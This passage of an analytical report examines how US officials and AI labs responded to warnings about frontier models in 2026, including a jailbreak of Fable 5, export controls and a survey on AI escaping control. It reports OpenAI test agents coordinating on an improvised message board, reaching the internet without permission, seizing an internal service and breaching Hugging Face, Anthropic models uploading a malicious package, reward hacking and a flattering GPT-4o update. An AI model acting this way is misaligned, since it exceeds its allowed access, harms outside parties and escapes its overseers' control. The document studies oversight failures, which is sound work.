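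By November 2025, Sacks was also questioning the motives behind the warnings, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion turning the public against AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Even if he was right about the money, the funding would not show whether the warnings were true.

### The announcement of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), posted on April 7, announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the company would not release the model to the public. Over a few weeks, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

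Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to companies including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organizations, so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. The same day, Willison (2026), an independent developer, published *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

Also on April 7, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), they wanted the banks to know about the risk and protect their systems. In Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, confirmed the meeting and said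 Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out."

The officials heard the warning, believed it and acted within hours, so none of the four stages of dismissal fits their response. They could also build on existing oversight, since bank regulators already required banks to hold capital against losses from cyberattacks and employed examiners who knew how the banks worked.

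The government had much less in place for dealing with the model itself. Its main body for testing AI was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. Dean Ball points out in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that CAISI had a budget of less than $10 million and no formal authorization from Congress. Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for the Trump administration, adds that the White House had just fired CAISI's new director because he came from Anthropic.

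The government had also damaged its relationship with Anthropic. In early 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Bailey (2026), in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready*, calls the result a self-inflicted blind spot, because a company with that label will find it hard to tell the government what is coming. The government was only partly cut off from warnings, though, since Anthropic had been discussing the model's abilities with American officials before the announcement.

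The ability itself was also conceivable. The Pentagon's research agency had held a contest for automated hacking systems in 2016, and AI models had been getting steadily better at reading code for a year. The administration seems mainly to have misjudged how soon the danger would arrive and how much preparation it deserved, which makes this largely a failure to believe. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, recalls telling someone in national security that he had worked on AI policy for nearly a decade, and being told, "No one cared about AI until Mythos."

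### Two months of changing signals

In early May, the White House was circulating a 16-page draft order that would have set up a review of the most capable models before their release. Hassett said one Wednesday that companies should have to prove models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug." By that evening, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles had backed away from the idea, saying the administration would empower innovators and not bureaucracy. Bailey thought the comparison with drugs was poor because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates stable products, while an AI model's behavior can change between testing and use.

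On May 21, Trump postponed signing a milder version of the order, under which companies would share new models voluntarily. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) reports that he was worried about losing America's lead over China and "didn't like certain aspects" of the text. Fortune (2026) attributes the delay to a last-minute campaign by Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, along with calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that develop AI. The industry was divided, however, and Semafor reports that OpenAI supported the order.

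Twelve days later, Trump signed an order that Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) describes as nearly identical to the shelved one. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the lobbying firm BGR, finds two notable differences. The government would get a model up to 30 days before the developer gave it to other trusted partners, instead of up to 90. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days. Officials would also have to consult the commerce secretary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) still opens by crediting America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation.

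By this point, few of the people involved were denying the danger. Ball reports that Sacks had said in an interview around the end of April that companies could not release models like Mythos to everyone as soon as they were ready. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) quotes Sacks calling the cyber risks "more on the real side." He had changed his mind about the danger but still opposed this remedy. The disagreement was about the burden of review and how much power it would give the government, so a better demonstration of what Mythos could do would not have settled it.

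Leicht and Phillips-Robins think the shorter window of a few weeks might be enough for companies to patch their software. They point out that it would be of little use against a model that helped people make biological weapons, because developing vaccines and stockpiling equipment take far longer.

### The June export order

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners. The table is based on Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026) gives the same start and end dates for the controls.

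| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 11, evening | Amazon tells administration officials that its researchers have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, according to a source at the company |
| June 12, about 5:30 p.m. | The government puts both models under export controls |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
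| June 26 | The government approves access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organizations |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The controls barred all foreigners from using the models, including citizens of allied countries, people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it blocked access for everyone.

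When Anthropic released Fable 5, it wrote that people would probably find some jailbreaks, or ways around the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), American officials, a British government institute and private testers had helped attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times and that nobody had objected. So both sides had thought about jailbreaks, and neither can have been astonished when one appeared two days after the release.

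But they had not agreed on how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government stepped in, or what it should do then. Richard Clarke's 1998 exercise with the hijacked Learjet had similarly shown that officials had no procedure for authorizing fighters, though they had considered the scenario. Anthropic and several other companies began drafting a scale for jailbreaks only after the order. The scale would rate how much new ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

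Amazon's jailbreak would probably have scored low. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested eight other models, including a small one of its own and some from other companies, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the response was far out of proportion. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask.

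A person familiar with the government's thinking gave Axios a different account, in which Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the affair by fixing the problem or pausing access. This is a reasonable complaint about the first day, because officials had heard from Amazon and at least five other companies and could not have known on Friday morning how serious the jailbreak was. Pausing briefly to check would have been a small precaution of the kind that is usually worth taking. However, the controls lasted 18 days, and the letter that imposed them did not explain the government's concern, so the company would have struggled to address it.

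The Commerce Department may have issued such a blunt order because it had few other tools. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the department most likely relied on a 2018 law that lets officials privately inform a company that it needs an export license. The department had often used this power to stop sales of chip technology to particular Chinese customers, but never so broadly. If Congress had given the government a way to order a brief suspension with stated reasons, officials might have used that instead.

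Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the order as further punishment for Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms. But Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that the administration also blocked the public release of OpenAI's latest model over similar fears, and lifted both restrictions at the end of June. Politics may still have affected how officials treated Anthropic, but it does not easily explain why they blocked OpenAI's release too.

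DW reports that, in a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks itself and address them. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests from programmers. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) concludes that the two sides were roughly where they had been before the order, apart from Anthropic's promises to cooperate more closely. Rinehart sees a larger change, arguing that companies remain free to release models in theory but now have to satisfy standards that officials devise in secret.

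### Britain and Canada

Other governments had less control over the models, though Britain had arguably done more to prepare. In 2023 the UK had set up an institute to test advanced AI, which was one of the groups that attacked Fable 5's safeguards before the release. British officials had their own evidence about the model when the US issued its order. But they had no say in the decision, and the ban on foreign users covered Britain too.

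In April, the Bank of England planned a meeting with leading banks and insurers about Mythos, and the Bank of Canada met Canada's major banks on April 10, three days after Anthropic's announcement. Neither central bank seems to have dismissed the warning, but reports of a meeting are weak evidence of preparation because they do not show what the banks did afterward. The following week, finance officials discussed Mythos at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) reported that they had far more questions than answers.

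The June order drew attention to the danger of relying on American technology, which foreign governments could do little about quickly. Some allies were already using Mythos to look for flaws in critical systems when an American decision about a jailbreak cut them off overnight. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country that depends on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight." When Fable 5 returned, Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American organizations, and The Decoder reported that it was unclear whether the EU would get access. European politicians had complained about this reliance for years. The danger was known but would have been expensive to avoid, so it was closer to unpalatable than unthinkable.

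### Reasons for doubt

Skeptics of Anthropic's warnings could point to an earlier case. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote text, for fear that people would use it to produce convincing fake news and spam. OpenAI released the full version that November and reported no strong evidence of misuse. In April 2026, someone who remembered this could reasonably wonder whether Anthropic was advertising its product by calling it too dangerous to sell. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed the events of June on "ridiculous fear mongering" by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

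Doubt of this kind is a reason to check a warning. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. He expects the company to announce a danger 90% of the time if there is one, and 50% of the time if there isn't, because the announcement is good publicity. The announcement should raise his estimate only to about 17%. He then calls some software makers who have used the model. If he expects them to confirm the danger 90% of the time if it is real and 10% of the time if it isn't, their confirmation should raise his estimate to about 64%.

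A call like that was possible with Mythos Preview from the first day because many of Anthropic's partners had already used the model for several weeks. Judging GPT-2's danger meant forecasting how people would behave, whereas engineers can test a software flaw. Bailey notes that Mozilla, using Mythos, fixed more security bugs in its Firefox browser in April than in the previous 15 months combined. By early May, Ball considered the charge of hype outdated, although he thought officials could still do great harm by overreacting.

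Ball's reason was that governments have mixed motives. A software company nearly always wants to repair a flaw in its product, but a spy agency may want to keep the flaw secret and use it. Giving the government control over a model like Mythos could therefore leave software less secure. Ball says one decision may have had this effect. Anthropic apparently asked the White House if it could share Mythos with more operators of critical infrastructure, and the White House refused. The refusal limited who could use the model, but it also left those operators without the best tool for finding flaws in their own systems.

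Overreaction could also make companies less willing to speak up. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that executives who have seen what happened to Anthropic might hesitate to tell the government if they find a dangerous biological ability in their next model. A hospital supervisor who has seen the last critic fare badly has much the same reason to stay quiet.

Ball thought that officials had consistently underrated the risks of AI, and that people who had ignored a danger would probably panic once it became visible enough. Events from April to June fit that prediction reasonably well. Officials who had spent 2025 opposing almost any oversight had no agreed procedure for it when they decided they needed some, so they used the one power they had. To build up CAISI in 2025, they would have needed to believe only that the danger was possible, and a larger testing budget would have cost very little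 compared with losing the models for 18 days.

### The survey of 111 practitioners

The events of spring 2026 involved a few senior officials, whose views may not have been typical. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of a wider group. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 people between April 30 and July 15. About 87% worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

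The median respondent put the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33%. Answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%, though 87% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. At the launch event, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, one of the survey's authors, described respondents as "very confident" that AI would escape human control. The median does not support that, since about half of them put the chance at one in three or lower. Their answers must also depend on what they counted as outside human control. Weeks after the survey closed, several labs disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, and a respondent who counted such episodes would have had to answer 100%.

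The sample probably leans toward people who take AI seriously. The institute looked for practitioners with relevant experience, and more than 93% of those who answered had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. People who think the subject is overblown are less likely to have done such work. A larger sample does not correct for who is in it, although the survey's foreword presents the sample of over 100 as protection against bias in either direction. The survey's funder and partner, the Future of Life Institute, hosts a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. This is a reason to read the questions closely, but it does not make the answers wrong. Two of the survey's four authors came from a separate organization, the Forecasting Research Institute.

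In the foreword, retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, write that practitioners have largely judged AI correctly but that their institutions have not acted on that judgment. They say this gap underlies all the other findings. If they are right, it is a clear case of the last stage of dismissal. Some survey answers are consistent with their view. Of the respondents who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. Asked about shortfalls in defending against AI threats, 59% named speed of response and 48% named legal and regulatory frameworks.

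However, the survey measured only judgment. The claim about action is an assessment in the foreword, and the events of May and June give it some support. The people who judge and the people who act may also be different. The Pentagon wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Imperfect alignment here refers to the risk that an AI system will not do what its makers intend. The Pentagon had considered this danger and weighed it differently from most of the respondents. In that case, closing the gap between judgment and action would require persuading its leaders, because better procedures alone would not change their minds.

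The survey began three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it cannot show whether practitioners were ahead of their leaders before April. Answers to the same questions from 2025 would have been far more useful for determining whether the government had ignored its own experts or the experts had been surprised too.

### Later in 2026

Politicians reacted quickly when labs disclosed the break-ins in July and August. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that a House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing and that a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Both steps could help establish what had happened, but neither gave the government a way to learn of such an ability before a model used it.

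Mauro quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, whose requests to policymakers at the survey's launch all concerned known dangers. Chaudhry wanted a program to get AI security tools to poorly funded defenders, such as water systems and rural power companies. He also wanted detailed talks with China about AI and the risks from cyberattacks and from biological and nuclear weapons. Because Congress is slow, he suggested working out what officials could do with their existing powers.

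On October 6, Anthropic began letting qualified security professionals use its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, with filters that block fewer requests. They can apply for one of three levels of access. This partly addresses Ball's concern that restrictions keep a good tool from defenders. But security teams have to apply, so the program may do little for a small water utility without one.

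## How frontier AI labs handled their own warning signs

Members of Congress and state attorneys general learned of the break-ins when the labs announced them in the summer of 2026, but some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, companies that develop the most capable AI models. Both have published reviews of what went wrong in their tests. The reviews are mostly about models and software, but they also contain some evidence about who noticed a problem, who heard about it and why the work continued.

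### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated test environment during a test of hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August 26 technical report, and the details of Hugging Face's announcement come from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

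| Date | What people saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team observes an agent (a model working on its own) using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to test agents that are using the message board and moving through the network | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
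| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of a shared internal service | Staff take the service offline, repair it and rebuild it |
| July 7 | No new warning | The hacking tests resume |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, and nobody at OpenAI notices | Nothing |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unidentified AI agent and says it has told law enforcement | The next day, OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its data is affected |
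| July 19 | A security tool raises an alert about OpenAI's own systems | Staff begin stopping the tests |
| July 20 | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face and connects the two events |
| July 21 | The public learns who was responsible | OpenAI announces it |

In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, the team saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. OpenAI has not explained what the team made of this or whom it told. The responders on June 27 knew more, and OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to let the test continue. One possible reason is that the test was supposed to produce hacking. Staff who expect suspicious activity will find it hard to tell when it has gone too far, so the test may have created its own noise, in Roberta Wohlstetter's sense.

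The leaders handling the July 5 incident still did not know about the message board eight days after responders had identified it. They could not consider a warning they had not received, so this was mainly a failure to pass information on. They treated the problem as a software flaw. Staff fixed the flaw, revoked the agents' credentials and told the software's developer. These steps were sensible, but by July 8 the agents had found another way onto the internet.

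The July 5 discovery was a near miss that, like the stuck valve in the factory example, gave staff reasons both to lower and to raise their estimate of the risk. The repair made agents less likely to use the same flaw again. But staff had also learned that agents had controlled an internal service for more than a week, which should have made another attempt to find a flaw seem more likely. Restarting two days later makes sense only if the repair reduced the estimated risk by more than this new evidence raised it.

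OpenAI's question to Hugging Face on July 17 may be the clearest failure to conceive of a scenario in the episode. Hugging Face had just described an attack by an autonomous AI agent, and less than two weeks earlier OpenAI had found its own agents breaking into its systems. Yet OpenAI approached Hugging Face as a possible victim. Many other people run AI agents, so the connection was less obvious then than it is now, but OpenAI could easily have asked whether any of its tests had been running that week.

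OpenAI discovered its connection to the Hugging Face attack only after an alert about activity that was not part of the attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they no longer worked. By then, Hugging Face's own investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server, so they might eventually have identified the source. OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

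In two accounts published on the same day, OpenAI judged the missed signals differently. Its technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," while the same sentence in a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should have." In the post, OpenAI also concedes that weaknesses in how staff escalated early warnings contributed to the incident, which is a stronger admission than the technical report makes. Neither document names a decision that someone ought to have made differently.

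### The warning about monitoring

Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the break-in. The employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no new security measures.

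The emails are better evidence than most recollections because they predate the event, and their complaint matches a gap that OpenAI later found. The company's systems for checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. The executives had heard the warning and could have acted on it without inventing anything. But reporters found the emails after the disaster, and without knowing how many other requests for more monitoring the executives received, nobody can say how far these two stood out.

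OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behavior, so it was testing them on a case it had already studied. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on June 27 people received an alert and let the test run.

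A new rule addresses that second problem. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Suppose a pause costs $50,000 and a break-in costs $20 million. Pausing is worthwhile if more than 1 alert in 400 is real, so a rule that favors stopping is easy to justify. But the responders in June correctly identified what the agents were doing and apparently did not consider it serious. The rule would have stopped that test only if its definition of a severe alert covered what they saw.

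*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times story, reports a spokesperson's reply that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously, has channels for raising concerns and recognizes that it needs to improve faster. Such channels are weak reassurance here, because the two employees had reached top executives without one and were still turned down.

Complaints about security at OpenAI go back further. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who said staff had raised concerns with leaders and the board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. These employees feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could steal the company's secrets. Their complaints are therefore evidence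 about how OpenAI prioritized security in general, but not a forecast that models would break out of a test.

OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff around the start of October, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes a public letter in which the three wrote that the firings were making colleagues "afraid to speak." OpenAI said that they had repeatedly broken its rules on handling information, and did not link the firings to the incident. Outsiders cannot settle who is right, because the company has not published its specific reasons. Colleagues don't know the reasons either, and not knowing why someone was fired can be enough to keep others quiet.

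### What the outside reviewers examined

OpenAI also invited three outside reviewers, who spent a total of six days on its premises. Two work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found about 1,200 agents on the message board, roughly 700 of which took part in the attack. Activity on that scale was hardly subtle, but it is unclear from a count made afterward how noticeable it was among everything else on the network.

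Their review covered June 26 to July 13, so it left out the late-May observation. It examined the agents' behavior, not the staff's decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's own report doesn't include any employee's reasoning either. Diane Vaughan had interviews with everyone on the *Challenger* teleconference, but the public has no participant's account of the advice on June 27.

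In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) find the investigation's limits more frightening than the details of the attack. The Decoder reports that METR itself has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to the word "rogue" because it draws attention away from the managers who decided how the tests would run. On the published evidence, their complaint is fair, because the reviews cover the agents' actions in detail but barely address why people let them continue. The Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries that may produce testimony on this question.

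### The flattering update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that flattered users, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In a review that May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had done well on its standard tests and that the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, had felt that the model's behavior was "slightly off."

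OpenAI gave favorable numbers more weight than its testers' vague unease, a decision it later called wrong. The company already knew that flattery was a danger. It had been discussing the problem for some time, and its published rules for model behavior discouraged flattery. But its pre-release checks didn't include a test for it, so the testers had no score to weigh against the favorable ones.

The user trial also had a weakness that staff could have spotted beforehand. People tend to like flattery, so a trial that measures what they like will favor a flattering model. OpenAI had also begun using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and it thought this change had probably weakened the influences that kept flattery in check. The training and the trial therefore shared a bias, so the favorable results were weaker evidence than two independent measures would have provided.

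Companies need not always defer to uneasy testers. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the previous year, but it did not report how testers had felt about them. If testers had disliked several that turned out well, overruling them again was defensible. The stronger criticism is that OpenAI could have held the update for a week and asked the testers to work out what was bothering them.

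Afterward, OpenAI promised to let such concerns block a launch even when the measurements look good. That promise fits the flattery case well, but it offers little protection during internal tests. It would not have covered the prototype that broke into Hugging Face in 2026, because that prototype was never going to reach a launch review.

### Anthropic's misconnected tests

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that on July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models and said it had stopped testing them on cybersecurity problems. By September 9 it had disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during a test. Anthropic examined all four in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

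The staff made the first mistake. A configuration error had connected the tests to the internet, but the staff believed the tests were isolated and told the models that everything they encountered was a simulation. Someone could have caught the error by trying to open an ordinary website from inside the test environment before starting, which required no foresight about advanced AI.

The models' behavior was a separate problem. They found evidence that their surroundings were real but discounted it and continued the task. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior reckless and misaligned, though it found no attempt at concealment. A correct network setting would have prevented the harm, but better training might have prevented it even with the wrong setting.

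The two safeguards were not independent, because the staff had passed their own mistaken belief on to the models. Suppose 1% of tests are connected by accident, and a model would ignore signs of this 10% of the time. Both safeguards would fail in 1 test in 1,000. If telling the model that everything is simulated makes it ignore the signs half the time, both would fail in 1 in 200. The announcement in the World Trade Center's south tower misled office workers in much the same way.

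Anthropic's cases became public only after OpenAI's, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that Meta reported a similar incident in the following weeks. The timing suggests that one company's disclosure prompted others to check their records or publish what they already knew. Outsiders could not count such events before July, and a lab whose agents reached the internet but did no damage might still have little reason to announce it. 杨's summary attributes more than a dozen troubling incidents to OpenAI, the most of any lab, but a company that searches harder and reports more will also have a longer list.

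### Habit, deadlines, errors and novelty

Staff at OpenAI saw something wrong in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, and each time the testing continued or soon resumed. Despite the resemblance to normalization of deviance, OpenAI's leaders on July 5 could hardly have become used to the warning signs, because they did not know what colleagues had seen before. The shuttle engineers, by contrast, knew about the earlier damage to their seals and had written down why they accepted it.

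Habit may explain more about how researchers saw cheating. Models often find unintended ways to score well on a task, which researchers call reward hacking, and OpenAI had studied the problem for a decade. It had fixed most of the cases it found, and the usual ones were as minor as looking up an answer online. Researchers who had seen many harmless shortcuts had some reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that the prototype had probed its surroundings more often as training went on. OpenAI does not mention anyone plotting that trend during training.

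Competition best explains the executives' reply to the two employees, since the executives gave the release schedule as their reason. It explains less about the June advice, because that came from on-call staff and the model mainly responsible had no release date. Competitive pressure also didn't stop OpenAI's leaders from slowing down once they believed the danger was serious enough. After the incident, OpenAI paused some training of models it planned to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, at what it called significant cost.

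Ordinary security errors played a part. Much of OpenAI's plan for preventing another incident is familiar: limiting access, separating networks and monitoring them more closely. These errors explain how a break-in was possible, but not why three sets of warnings over six weeks failed to prevent it. A company with the same weaknesses but better communication might have stopped the tests in June.

OpenAI puts more weight on the incident's novelty. In its technical report, it calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization, and argues that such behavior does not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Similarly, the Apollo 1 test did not fit NASA's criteria for a hazardous test. Cooperation among hundreds of agents that were supposed to work separately was probably hard to foresee.

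Other parts of the incident were not new. OpenAI's framework set risk levels for models with dangerous hacking abilities, and the company had already rated GPT-5.6, which played a smaller part in the attack, as "High." Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought the incident might belong in the more serious "Critical" category (Fortune, 2026). The creators of the hacking test had also suggested that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The count needed only existing test results, so someone could have made it before the incident and removed the unsolved tasks or watched them more closely.

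Novelty can also excuse people who did not predict in April that agents would leave each other messages, but it is a weaker excuse by July, when some of the company's own staff had already seen agents do it. The response lacked a way to get what those staff knew to whoever could stop the tests.

### Employees who doubt that the models are safe to release

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to the article, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. "Many" is imprecise, and employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Still, the report suggests that some people inside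 the labs could imagine a disaster.

Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Who is right depends partly on whether the technical problems have solutions and partly on whether a lab that stops would make the world safer or just fall behind a less careful competitor. More exercises in imagining disasters would not settle the disagreement. An employee who expects the competitor to carry on can believe the danger is real and still keep working on the next model.

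OpenAI said that new safety requirements could delay its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow development or hold models back. Outsiders can check these statements more easily than a general commitment to safety, because they can see when a model comes out. But they cannot see how much a company uses a model internally, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic warned that keeping a model inside a company does not make it safe. The Hugging Face incident supports that warning, since OpenAI had never meant to release the model mainly responsible.

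## Tests of methods meant to counter dismissal

Psychologists, consultants and commissions of inquiry have suggested many ways to make organizations take unwelcome scenarios more seriously. Researchers have tested only a few of them, and most of the tests measured what people thought of or how confident they felt, not what they did next.

The methods suit different stages of dismissal. Listing what could go wrong may turn up a scenario nobody had conceived of, or give a worried engineer a chance to mention one. A critic may weaken the belief that a danger is unlikely, and an outside body can pass on a warning that a manager would have left out. These methods would do little if a hospital board accepted the warning but spent the money on a scanner instead. The usual proposal for that problem is a rule, agreed in advance, that requires a particular action when a particular sign appears.

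### Premortems

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the premortem, an exercise in which a team assumes that its plan has already failed. After the team hears the plan, the leader announces that it has failed spectacularly. Members spend a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally be too polite to mention. Each person then reads out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, until every reason has been listed. The manager later uses the list to strengthen the plan.

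Much of the premortem procedure is meant to get people to raise concerns they would otherwise keep to themselves. Everyone writes before anyone speaks, so nobody has to wait for someone else to object, and a fact that only one person knows has a good chance of coming up. In one of Klein's examples, a team member who had said nothing at a long kickoff meeting pointed out during the premortem that software for planning air campaigns would take hours to run on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The example is encouraging, but it comes from the method's inventor and describes a project that went well.

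According to Collins, in *The premortem*, a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people who imagined an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons. Klein cites this one study for his claim that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%, but the study did not show that the additional reasons were correct.

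Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins ran a more direct test in 2010. They asked 178 university students to judge a lockdown plan for an H1N1 influenza outbreak, under five experimental conditions. Collins reports that the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose again, most of all in the premortem group.

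Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. If a plan has a 70% chance of working, a student whose confidence drops from 90% to 75% has become more accurate, while one whose confidence drops from 70% to 55% has become less accurate. The experiment measured no outcome that could distinguish these cases. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students judging a university's plan for dealing with a security breach. In a second experiment with 43 students, premortems done in groups had about the same effect as those done alone, though a sample that small could easily miss a difference.

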